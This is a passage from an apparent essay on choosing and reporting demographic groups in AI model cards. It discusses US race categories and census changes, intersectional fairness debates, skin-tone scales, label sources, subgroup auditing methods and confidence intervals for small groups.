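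OMB also merged two questions. Until 2024, forms asked whether a person was Hispanic and then asked their race separately. Many Hispanic people found that none of the listed races fitted them. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of them, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. People can now answer the combined question with just "Hispanic or Latino". Agencies must also ask for more detail by default, such as Chinese, Filipino or Vietnamese within Asian. OMB chose the largest groups for these detailed categories because small samples often prevent agencies from publishing a group's results.

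The 2024 standard remains in force, but the government is applying it slowly and in places retreating from it. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to bring existing forms into compliance. OMB (2025) extended that deadline, and DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended* gives the new date as September 28, 2029. OMB (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for the change, 18 months later than first required. The Census Bureau (2024) had intended to use the combined question in the 2030 census and the American Community Survey, a large continuous survey. The 2027 survey will not use it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

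In September 2026 the government went further, proposing in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the census stop asking about race and ethnicity. The bureau wants the count to be "colorblind". According to Contreras's *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (2026), the survey could still ask, and the bureau could take people's race from government records. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then be deciding what race people are. The proposal leaves open whether records would replace people's own answers. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 public comments. The administration is due to send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, 2027. Legal challenges are likely, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping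 changes to the census* (2026).

If the rule takes effect, developers who want to check whether a test set resembles the American population will have to rely on surveys and records. Surveys are least reliable for the smallest groups, which developers are most likely to have missed.

Category names can also mean different things in different countries. In Britain, "Asian" usually suggests people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, while many Americans think first of Chinese, Korean or Filipino people. British and American results for "Asian faces" may therefore describe largely different groups. A developer can prevent most of this confusion with one line in the model card that identifies the list of categories used, its country and its year.

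### How finely to divide a group

The official Asian category covers Japanese, Indian and Hmong Americans, whose incomes, languages and histories differ widely. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested whether a model treats such groups more equally when its developer trains it with finer labels, using 2018 American Community Survey records for California.

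The study's models were an ordinary neural network and five algorithms designed to make predictions fairer across groups. They were trained to predict whether a person has a high income and whether their commute takes more than 20 minutes. Each algorithm learned from data on the same people under three sets of labels. The first put all Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group, the second separated Asian people from Pacific Islanders, and the third used more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The data also included Black and white people in all three cases.

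Wang and colleagues evaluated every algorithm the same way, regardless of which labels it had learned from. They calculated its true positive rate for each of the ten-plus groups and took the largest difference between any two. They repeated each run five times with different splits of the data.

Training on the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap on those same groups. On the travel task, the smallest gap, about 3 percentage points (give or take 1), came from one of the fairness algorithms trained with two groups. On other combinations of task and algorithm, the finest labels did best. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons coarser labels can help. An algorithm that sees few examples of a group may learn the quirks of those examples instead of a general pattern, and some groups may be similar enough, for a given task, to benefit from being pooled.

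In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues compared three common ways of handling people who had ticked "Other" for race when training an algorithm. These people are a distinct group, since 97% of those who chose "Other" in the 2000 census also identified as Hispanic. The researchers kept "Other" as a separate group, moved each person into the racial group of the person with the most similar record, or left the whole group out. Then they measured how accurate each algorithm was for the people in "Other".

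Keeping the group separate was often best for predicting whether someone had a job, as the history of the category would suggest. For predicting income, no approach was consistently best, and two of the algorithms did better when the researchers moved people into other groups. Two other algorithms could not make predictions for a group missing from their training data, which is a practical reason not to leave people out.

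These results do not justify publishing coarse tables, because the experiments varied only the labels used in training. They could detect unequal treatment of Hmong or Cambodian people because the evaluation always separated those groups. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing training labels by experiment, guided by knowledge of the setting, while evaluating at the finest level possible and showing the uncertainty for small groups. Their evidence comes from one state, one year and a few tasks chosen for convenience. They present it as proof that the problem can arise and do not estimate how often it does. Developers should therefore state the training labels and the reporting labels separately in a model card, because readers will otherwise assume they are the same.

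### Letting the data form the groups

If every list of categories is open to dispute, a designer could try to group people without one. In *Racial Categories in Machine Learning* (2019), Benthall and Haynes argue that a designer who ignores race stops measuring racial inequality and so helps it persist, while one who sorts people by race reinforces a classification that was created to rank them. They propose letting an algorithm look for patterns of segregation in the data, such as who lives near whom, and using the resulting "race-like" groups when making a system fairer.

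Such groups are attractive because they would reflect how people are actually separated. They could capture a divide that the official categories miss, and become less distinct as that divide narrowed.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna et al., 2020) criticises the idea of replacing racial categories with clusters of similar records. It argues that fairness researchers too often treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a product of institutions and of relations between groups. On that view, a cluster is a poor substitute for a racial category because the category's history is a large part of what makes unequal treatment unjust. Clusters are also harder to use in practice. A Black applicant can ask whether a model rejects Black people more often, but applicants don't know which cluster they belong to, and courts and newspapers wouldn't know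 how to interpret results for one.

Wang and colleagues are closer to the critics' view. They warn that an algorithm without human oversight might put a non-binary person in a gender group they don't belong to, though they are less concerned about regrouping that draws on expert knowledge, as with "Other".

The two sides may disagree more about reporting than about training. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns hidden groups from attributes such as sex, race and income, and trains a model to do better on whichever group it serves worst. The evaluation, however, uses ordinary groups defined beforehand, which the algorithm never received as labels. Using different groups for training and reporting seems sensible. An algorithm can find whatever groups help it learn, and its developer can search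 the errors for groups that nobody thought of, but the model card still needs to report results for groups whose members can recognise themselves.

### Where to cut age and skin tone

Age and skin tone have no natural boundaries, so a developer has to choose where to divide the groups, and that choice can make a gap look small or large. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 people and makes mistakes on 5% of those under 60, 8% of those from 60 to 74, and 25% of those aged 75 and over.

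| Age | People | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 40–59 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 60–74 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| 75 and over | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The gap in error rates between younger and older people depends on the age that separates the two groups, even when the model and its mistakes stay the same. American law protects workers from age discrimination from the age of 40, so a developer of hiring software has a good reason to divide the groups there. The error rate is then 5% for the younger group and 9.3% for the older one, a gap of about 4 points. The United Nations generally counts people as older from 60, and dividing the groups at that age gives a gap of nearly 9 points. A hospital might care most about patients over 75, and dividing them there gives a gap of more than 19 points.

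Several narrow age bands are safer than a single cutoff, provided each band has enough people. If only two groups are feasible, a developer can choose the cutoff before looking at the results and explain the choice in the card. Readers have more reason to be suspicious when a card uses "young" and "old" without giving ages, as the smile detector's card does.

For skin tone, the developer must first choose a scale. Mitchell and colleagues name the Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru also used. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to judge how much ultraviolet light a patient could safely receive, classifying skin by how readily it burns and tans. The original version dealt with white skin, and doctors added the two darkest of the six types later, so the scale makes several distinctions among light-skinned people but few among dark-skinned people. Annotators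 also cannot tell from a photograph how someone's skin reacts to the sun, so tests of face software use the types as rough shades of colour instead.

The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone Scale, which Google released in 2022 for uses that include testing image software. Annotators compare a face with printed or on-screen swatches, so the label records the skin tone they see. The scale separates more shades of brown and black skin than the six-type Fitzpatrick scale does. But with ten shades, neighbouring ones look alike, and two annotators will disagree more often than they would with six. Lighting can shift a face by a shade or more on either scale.

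| | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 types | 10 shades |
| Original purpose | Dosing ultraviolet light | Describing the range of human skin tones |
| Basis of the label | How skin burns and tans | Match with a colour swatch |
| Main weakness in testing image software | Few distinctions among darker skins | Neighbouring shades are hard to tell apart |

The Monk scale seems the better choice for most new tests of image software, because errors are often concentrated on darker skin and the extra shades help locate them. The Fitzpatrick scale makes it easier to compare results with older studies. Results can't be converted exactly between the two scales, and no set of Monk shades is certain to include the same people as the "darker" group in Gender Shades. A card that reports on "darker skin" therefore needs to name the scale and the steps included.

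### Who assigns the label

OMB distinguishes four sources of information about a person's race: the person, someone who knows them (such as another member of the household), an existing record, and an observer who judges by appearance. Developers of AI systems often add a fifth, a program that estimates race from a face, voice or name.

OMB requires agencies to use people's own reports wherever possible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend self-identified labels or labels that the developer clearly marks as perceived, depending on the setting. When neither is available, they suggest using public figures whose identities are known.

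Self-identification is an obvious first choice, since people know more about their own identity than a stranger does. But their answers depend on the form. In interviews for the 2024 revision, about half of the people who had described themselves as both Black and Latino when they signed up ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the new combined question. A large national test found no significant drop in the number of Afro-Latinos, so the interviews may overstate the problem. The government's advisers had also wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group". In testing, it made people considerably less likely to choose more than one, and OMB dropped it.

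The number of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. Contreras reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to changes in the census question and in how it processed the answers.

Perceived labels are sometimes the better choice, such as when studying a landlord who turns people away because they look Black to him. Some commenters on the US standard argued that an observer's judgement measures something different from identity and suits research on discrimination by appearance. A developer who worries that a model has learned from decisions like the landlord's may also want perceived race. Asking people their gender makes more sense for a service that should work equally well for everyone who considers themselves a woman. When annotators supply the labels, Mitchell and colleagues want the dataset's documentation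 to include who they were, their instructions and pay, and how often they agreed.

Labels guessed by a program cost the least and carry the most risk. Even random labelling mistakes shrink a real gap between groups. Suppose a model makes mistakes about 10% of the 900 people in group A and 30% of the 100 people in group B, and a labelling program puts a tenth of each group into the other. The "B" row now contains 90 people from B and 90 from A, so its error rate is 20%. The "A" row stays at about 10%, so the measured gap is half the real one. The smaller group's result is distorted most, because a small fraction of a large group can equal or outnumber the smaller group's own members.

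Labels guessed by a program distort the results more if the program fails on the same people as the model under test. In Gender Shades, two commercial programs classified about a third of the darker-skinned women as men. An evaluator who used either program to label a test set would have counted those women, and any mistakes the new model made about them, in the results for men. Before relying on guessed labels, a developer should compare them with people's own answers for a sample from each group and publish how often the two differ.

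### The cost of collecting labels

Sorting people into groups requires sensitive information that some of them would rather not give. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which groups they may responsibly infer and how to store the labels.

Permission to use people's data is hard to obtain. Developers who collect photographs from the web often check the licence, but Barocas and colleagues point out that the photographer usually chose it, and the person in the picture may never have heard of the dataset. An Illinois law on biometric information has led to much litigation over whether companies may collect and use such data. Consent is clearer when developers ask people directly, as Facebook did when it paid actors to appear in test videos and state their own age and gender. But this is expensive, and it puts the work of proving a fault on the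 people who suffer from it. Researchers also found that many people with disabilities were unable to record and upload the speech or video samples that might have improved a system for them.

A collection of faces labelled by ethnicity can help a developer find unequal errors, but someone else could use it to build a program that picks out members of a minority. Buolamwini and Gebru limited access to their photographs to non-commercial researchers for this kind of reason. As a result, companies that wanted to test their own products had to assemble a similar set themselves and could not reproduce the original exactly.

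Barocas and colleagues observe that some people may not want an evaluation at all, even an informative one. A record of who is transgender, or who lacks legal status, can do more damage if misused than a model's errors. Members of a group the police already watch closely may see little benefit in a face matcher that recognises them more reliably. Barocas and colleagues ask who should decide in such cases but don't answer.

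The argument for labeling people by group is also strong. Without labels, nobody can show that a model fails a group, and the developer can keep saying that it has seen no evidence of a problem. A person who suspects unfair treatment cannot gather the figures alone. This argument should normally outweigh the objections for attributes such as sex and age, where disclosure usually carries little danger and comparison is easy.

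The case for collecting labels is weaker where people could lose their jobs or be put in danger if the attribute were exposed. Even then, a developer has options between labelling everyone and labelling nobody. A few hundred paid volunteers can supply labels for a test, so the company doesn't have to record anything about its customers. The form can include "prefer not to say", which OMB does not allow on federal forms because it wants complete data. An organisation that the group trusts can hold the labels and return only the totals. If the group still refuses, the developer can list the attribute as relevant but not evaluated and give the refusal as the reason.

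## How many attributes to combine, and where to stop

After choosing attributes and categories, a developer still has to decide which ones to combine. Suppose a bank's model accepts 500 of 1,000 loan applicants.

| | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 300 | 110 | 37% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 190 | 63% |
| Darker-skinned men | 300 | 190 | 63% |
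| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All men | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| All women | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| All darker-skinned people | 400 | 200 | 50% |

A model card with only the last four rows would show no difference between the groups, even though lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women fare far worse than the other two combinations. Each of these two groups has 40 fewer acceptances than half its members, and each of the other two has 40 more. The four differences from half must be the same size for the rates for men, women, lighter skin and darker skin all to be 50%. But a shortfall of 40 loans is much worse for a group of 100 than for a group of 300. Buyl and De Bie (2022) use a similar example in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* and also point out that the smallest combination fares worst.

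Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Fairness gerrymandering means that a model looks fair on the groups reported but treats some combination of them badly. The term comes from drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though fairness gerrymandering can happen by accident. In the paper's example, a model accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else, yet passes separate checks by race and gender.

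Comparing groups by a single attribute can also mislead in real data. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) examined a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. Its false negative rate, the share of candidates who passed but were predicted to fail, was 1.7% for men and 0.6% for women, so the model did not seem to disadvantage women. For Black women, however, the rate was 3.9%, more than twice the 1.5% for white men. Comparing candidates only by race gave 1.0% for white candidates and 2.6% for non-white candidates, but the non-white group included both Black men, whose rate was 6.5%, and Asian women, whose rate was 0.2%.

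### Kong's dilemma

Reporting combinations would have exposed all of these gaps, but there are very many of them. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, mention surveys with 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. Combining these gives 840 groups, even before gender or age is included. A test set of 10,000 people would have about 12 people per group on average, and many groups would be empty.

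The philosopher Youjin Kong argues that this is more than a practical problem. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) describes a company whose hiring model was trained on 25 years of applications to identify people likely to stay at least four years and be promoted. Most of the employees who did so were white men, and the company hardly ever promoted Asian women, so the model rates Asian women lower. The company could correct this by requiring equal hiring rates for every combination of race and gender.

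But suppose the model also prefers Asian men who hold visas and have degrees from East Coast universities to Asian men who are American citizens and have degrees from the West Coast. Should the company protect the second group too, or did its members do less well by coincidence? Kong considers both possible answers bad. The company can keep splitting groups until each contains one person, or it can stop somewhere, which means choosing the protected groups arbitrarily and bringing back the gerrymandering it set out to remove.

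Splitting groups until each contains one person is unworkable. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations, and a model's error rate for a single person is either 0% or 100%, which cannot show discrimination. Kong adds that requiring equal chances between individuals ignores race and gender altogether, although the point of combining attributes was to detect bias against women of colour. Kearns and colleagues also accept that nobody can require fairness for every possible group, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group of people it gets wrong.

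The dispute is therefore about where to stop adding attributes. One common stopping point is the list of attributes that the law protects. Kong objects that the law can be slow to recognize injustice, as it was with sexual orientation and gender identity. Another is to include only groups with enough data for reliable statistics, but this leaves out people who may be missing from the data because of discrimination.

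Some groups do not appear in the data. Kong cites nonbinary researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock's experience with airport body scanners. The operator must press a button for male or female, and the scanner then compares the passenger's body with what is typical for that sex. Costanza-Chock sets off an alarm either way. An evaluator could not compare false alarms for nonbinary passengers with those for anyone else, because the system has no nonbinary category.

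### Combined categories and combined oppressions

Kong also objects, more fundamentally, that researchers who equalise rates across combined categories ignore the oppression that Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality is about. Her idea concerns how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. Some face classifiers, for example, did worst on darker-skinned women. Kong attributes this partly to collections of photographs made up mostly of white men, badly paid workers who gathered the pictures, and technology companies with few Black women among their developers. Equalising error rates would not change any of these conditions.

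Kong also does not accept that equal rates are always fair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, an algorithm that admits a third of each group will take ten white men and one Black woman. According to an estimate from 2016, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in philosophy in the United States. Kong thinks a fair algorithm might admit two or all three of the Black women to counteract the conditions that keep the number so low.

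This argument is strongest against equal acceptance rates. It is harder to apply to error rates, because making a face matcher misidentify more white men would not make it fairer. Reporting a high error rate for Black women in a model card is useful even if lowering it would not end racism, but equal rates in the card's table are not enough to call a model "intersectionally fair".

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) found that most researchers do treat the two as the same thing. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, they rated 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality on six themes from the sociological literature. Nearly all (97%) dealt with complexity, often just by multiplying the number of groups. Only 53% engaged with power, which is central to the theory, even though a paper could qualify by touching on just one of several questions about it. One study created its "intersectional"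 variable by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns. Others took their groups or thresholds from anti-discrimination law and cited Crenshaw in support, although her article criticises that law.

Ovalle and colleagues want researchers who compare subgroups to explain the history and social setting of those groups. They do not reject the comparisons themselves. A developer can follow this advice in a model card with little effort. For example, if a table shows that a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with older Black women, the developer could add two sentences below it explaining who collected the recordings and why so few of these women were among the speakers.

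### Choosing groups by their history

The critics' emphasis on oppression suggests one answer to the dilemma, which is to report a few combinations of attributes with a known history of disadvantage in the setting where people will use the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask developers to consider which groups are vulnerable. Kong would have researchers talk to the people involved, such as defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges for a model that predicts reoffending. Under this approach, the table for an American hiring model would include Black women, however few are in the test set, but would leave out men with West Coast degrees unless someone can show a pattern of unfair treatment.

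The resulting table is short, and readers can recognise themselves in it. But the approach works only for problems somebody has already noticed. Groups with lawyers and campaigners leave a better record of their complaints than groups without them. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker on how companies learn about other problems: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

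Models can also fail in ways unrelated to past discrimination. For example, a face classifier may do badly on older people in bright light because of how cameras and training photographs interact. Studying past discrimination would not lead a developer to test that combination.

### Reporting the finest groups that the data allow

After their census experiments, Wang and colleagues recommended evaluating models on the finest groups available, and a mathematical argument also supports this. In *Intersectional Fairness*, Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023) of the AI auditing company Holistic AI prove that equal rates in the finest groups guarantee equal rates in all the broader groups made from them. For instance, the rate for all women is an average of the rates for lighter- and darker-skinned women, weighted by their numbers, so it lies between the two. Merging groups can therefore narrow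 the largest gap in a table but never widen it. In the bank example, the gap between the best- and worst-treated combinations is 53 percentage points, and merging them by gender or by skin tone reduces it to zero.

The proof shows why a developer should begin with fine groups. It helps less in deciding when to stop adding attributes, because it covers only the attributes used to define those groups. Equal rates for every combination of race and gender do not guarantee equal rates for disabled women. A developer also usually cannot confirm that the finest groups have equal rates, because chance alone produces large differences between very small groups.

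Reporting "the finest groups that the data allow" also leaves the decision to whoever collected the data. A group of eight people drops out of the table, and Kong points out that it may be that small because of the disadvantage the evaluation is meant to detect. According to Ghosh and colleagues, developers tend to either leave such groups out as statistically insignificant or merge them with other minorities into one "protected" category, where good results for the others can again hide a bad result for one. If a developer lists the combinations that were too small to report, readers at least know which groups were not evaluated.

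Buyl and De Bie also warn against dividing people into very fine categories. Doing so assumes that everyone fits neatly into one, but disability, for example, varies greatly from person to person.

### Auditing every group that a rule can describe

Kearns and colleagues propose that a developer choose a kind of rule for forming groups, rather than the groups themselves, and check every group that such rules can describe. The developer lists the protected attributes and decides what form the rules may take. The simplest form joins conditions with "and", as in "women and over 60". A more flexible one gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weights for each person, and puts everyone above a certain total in the group. The model must have roughly the same acceptance rate, or false positive rate, in every group as in the whole population. Larger differences are allowed in groups that make up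 little of the population.

These rules can describe an enormous number of groups, but they exclude contrived ones such as "everyone the model got wrong", unless those people happen to share protected attributes. This restriction lets Kearns and colleagues avoid splitting groups down to individuals.

To search so many groups, Kearns and colleagues treat the audit as a prediction problem. An auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. In the bank example, an auditor who knows only the applicants' gender, or only their skin tone, will be right half the time, which is no better than chance. But an auditor who knows both can guess that the model refuses darker-skinned women and accepts everyone else. This guess is right for 90 of the darker-skinned women and 490 of the other applicants, or 58% of the total. If a rule predicts better than chance, it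 identifies a group that the model treats differently. If no permitted rule does, there is no such group of any substantial size within the chosen family. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing and prediction are equivalent in this sense, so programs that learn to predict can also serve as auditors.

Auditing is equivalent to learning the best rule of this kind, so it is also notoriously hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues show that even for simple "and" rules, there are populations for which no method can find the unfairly treated group in a reasonable time as the number of attributes grows. The theorem depends on standard but unproven assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve quickly. It also covers only the worst case, so it does not show that auditing an ordinary loan or hiring model will be hard.

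The theorem hardly matters for most model cards, because a computer can check every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 finest groups, or 59,049 groups if we include those that leave some attributes unspecified. Filippi and colleagues describe a quick way to do this check, which is to count the people and acceptances in each finest group once, then add those counts to get the broader groups. A laptop can do this in seconds. Checking every combination becomes hard with dozens of attributes, or with continuous ones such as income.

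Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor to train fairer models. A learner proposes a model, the auditor looks for the group that the model treats worst, and the learner adjusts the model to treat that group more fairly. This cycle repeats thousands of times. The researchers tested the method on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. They used 18 protected attributes, mostly about race, such as the share of Black residents and the ethnic make-up of the police. The resulting models ranged from one that was wrong about 12% of the time, with some remaining unfairness, to one that was wrong about 21% of the time, with no unfairness that the auditor could detect. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong 30% of the time.

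So checking a vast number of groups is feasible, though in this case removing the last of the unfairness made the models considerably less accurate. But the auditor used a quick approximate method and could have missed a group. The researchers also trained and evaluated the models on the same records, so the figures may make the models look somewhat better than they are.

Multicalibration applies the same idea to models that produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it independently at about the same time. A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, about 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% chance of default should default. A model can meet this standard overall even if 5% of the older women with that score default and 15% of the younger men do. It would then overstate the risk of lending to the women. Multicalibration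 requires the probabilities to be about right within every group that a stated family of rules can describe.

An audit of this kind is thorough only for the attributes on the developer's list. Kearns and colleagues mention a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules. Facebook protected any group defined by combining listed attributes such as race and sex. The list did not include age, so the rules protected white men but not Black children.

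Kong regards the restriction to large groups that a computer can easily find as another arbitrary choice. That seems too harsh, because rules written down in advance are easier to criticize than a handpicked table. If age is missing, anyone can see that and ask for it. But the objection about small groups still stands. More flexible rules have another problem, since they can define a group by a weighted sum of 18 attributes. Such a group may be useful to an engineer, but no member of the public could tell whether they belong to it.

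### Searching for the groups where the model fails

Other methods search directly for the group with the greatest unfairness. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses optimisation software to choose which conditions, such as "woman" or "over 60", to combine. Unlike an approximate auditor, the software can prove that no other combination is worse, although this may take a very long time when there are many attributes. Němeček and colleagues prefer "and" rules to weighted sums because an "and" rule gives a single group that people can name, whereas a weighted sum can combine parts of several groups.

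They also prove that, under their measure of unfairness, the worst group is the one whose share of the accepted people differs most from its share of the refused people. In the bank example, darker-skinned women are 2% of those accepted and 18% of those refused, a difference of 16 points. Lighter-skinned men, at 22% and 38%, also differ by 16 points, although the bank accepts 37% of them and only 10% of darker-skinned women. The two groups tie because the measure depends on a group's size as well as its treatment. Which group counts as worst therefore depends on how the developer defines unfairness, and the developer has to disclose that definition.

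A search can cover more than demographic attributes. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested gender classifiers on three public collections of faces, and combined attributes such as race and age with features of the picture, including lighting, sharpness and glasses. On one collection, UTKFace, a classifier was right 92.3% of the time overall and 86.6% of the time on the brightest pictures, the worst result for any single picture condition. In the worst combination of personal attributes and picture conditions, its accuracy was only 65.9%. A table by race and age, or one by lighting, would not have shown a failure that large.

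Aslam and colleagues then retrained the classifiers in several ways and repeated the search after each one. No method worked best throughout. For the UTKFace classifier, the method that narrowed the gap most, from 26.4 points to 16.7, did so partly by lowering overall accuracy to 89.4%, though it also raised accuracy in the worst group to 72.7%. Another method left a slightly wider gap of 18.5 points, but its accuracy was higher both in the worst group (74.2%) and overall (92.7%). If a model card reported only the gap, readers would wrongly conclude that the first method produced the better model.

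The results for the worst groups may be unreliable. Aslam and colleagues excluded groups below a minimum size but do not give that size, or the number of faces in the worst groups. A result of 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, so the group may have been quite small. When a program ranks hundreds of small groups, some will rank near the bottom by chance. Kearns and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier attempt to search all possible groups, which risked finding patterns that existed only in that dataset.

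The usual remedy is to search one dataset for groups with poor results, then test those groups on another. If a classifier is right for 66% of a group in the first dataset and 90% in the second, the first result was probably mostly chance. This requires more data, which is scarcest for the groups that most need checking. Němeček and colleagues concede that their method is unreliable for very small groups, but argue that evaluating as many groups as possible is still worthwhile.

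### In what sense the choice is arbitrary

Each of these replies still requires judgement, because someone has to interpret the history, collect the data, list the attributes or define "worst". Kong is right that no fact about a dataset determines where to stop, but that doesn't make every stopping point equally good. Similarly, nothing in biology makes 18 the correct voting age instead of 17 or 19, but there are good reasons to set the limit near 18 and none to set it at 40.

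Readers can judge a developer's reason for reporting, merging or leaving out groups by asking whether it would be just as convincing if the results had been different. "We report women over 50 separately because most past complaints came from them" passes this test, and so does "we had only nine applicants in this group". "We combined everyone over 40" fails if the developer had already seen poor results for people over 60. It is also a bad reason to report results by marital status that the dataset happened to have a column for it.

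The replies also work better together, because they miss different things. The developer of the German warehouse-hiring model could use the history of complaints to choose a few combinations in advance, then search all the others. The card's entry might read: "We report results for women and men in four age bands, because most past complaints came from women over 50. We also searched every combination of sex, age band and first language with at least 100 applicants. The model wrongly rejected men under 25 whose first language is not German more often than any other group, and a second sample confirmed this." A reader who thinks the developer should have included disability can now argue for it.

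The same approach partly settles Kong's example of the Asian men with West Coast degrees. A search would identify this group, and newer records would show whether employees like them really do less well. If they don't, the model has learned a coincidence and is turning away good applicants, which the company should correct whether or not the group has a history of oppression. If they do, the company should find out why before it lets a model act on the pattern. Whether this gap matters as much as the one that affects Asian women depends on how much weight one gives to a long history of exclusion. More data cannot settle that, and Kong is right to call the choice political.

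## Measuring performance when groups are small

However a developer chooses which combinations to report, most will contain few people, so their results will vary a lot by chance. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 people, sorted by sex (2 categories), race (the 7 official US categories), age (5 bands) and disability (yes or no). That makes 2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140 full combinations, with about 71 people in each if all are the same size. Including broader groups, such as women or disabled people under 30, brings the total to 431.

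In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 possible groups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, even without age. If 10,000 people were divided evenly among these groups, each would have about four people, so a single mistake would change a group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

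Groups in real data also vary greatly in size. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) sorted 5,000 hospital patients into only 32 groups, and 8 of those groups had fewer than ten people.

### Margins of error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of similar people would give a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error measures how much the result tends to vary. For a proportion p measured on n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In large samples, the measured figure falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. Adding and subtracting this margin gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of true values compatible with the sample. At 85% accuracy, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way for 50 people and 2 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four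 times as many people.

| Attributes combined | Number of groups | Average people per group | 95% margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 2,500 | 1.4 points |
| Two | 87 | 690 | 2.7 points |
| Three | 188 | 213 | 4.8 points |
| Four | 140 | 71 | 8.3 points |

The gap between two groups' results is less certain than either result, because both results vary. For two groups of 71, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points.

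The n in the formula is often smaller than the size of the group. Sensitivity, for example, depends only on the people who have the condition. If 10% of people have it, a group of 71 contains about seven cases, and each one changes the measured sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. For a model that truly catches 80% of cases, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. A card that gives the size of each group but not the number of positive cases makes sensitivity look much more certain than it is.

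Repeated measurements of the same person cause a similar problem. One speech-recognition dataset that Herlihy and colleagues use has 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers. A program that has trouble recognizing someone's speech will probably fail on most of their clips, so a tester learns much less from 40 clips of one speaker than from one clip from each of 40 speakers.

### A better interval for small counts

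The usual confidence interval is unreliable when counts are small. If a model catches seven cases out of seven, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true detection rate is known exactly. If it catches six out of seven, the interval runs from 60% to 112%, even though a rate can't exceed 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

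(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model catches seven out of seven cases, Wilson's method gives a range of 65% to 100% for its true rate. For six out of seven, the range is 49% to 97%. The usual method calculates the range from the observed rate, while Wilson's includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. A model that catches only 65% of cases would still catch seven out of seven in about one test in 20, so a perfect score on seven cases is weak evidence that a model catches nearly every case.

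Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for samples of 40 or fewer. They also show that the usual interval can fail in much larger samples when the event is rare, as false matches in face recognition often are. If the true rate is 0.5%, the usual 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 people, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make much the same recommendation for tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The free Python library SciPy can calculate Wilson intervals in a line or two of code, so there is little reason to use the usual interval in a model card.

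These intervals account only for chance variation in which examples were sampled. The smile detector's results for older men came from photographs of celebrities, and no interval accounts for how celebrities differ from other older men.

### What chance alone produces

Now suppose the model in the example is exactly 85% accurate for all 140 combinations. A developer who tests each one at the 5% level will still flag about seven of them, and will almost always flag at least one.

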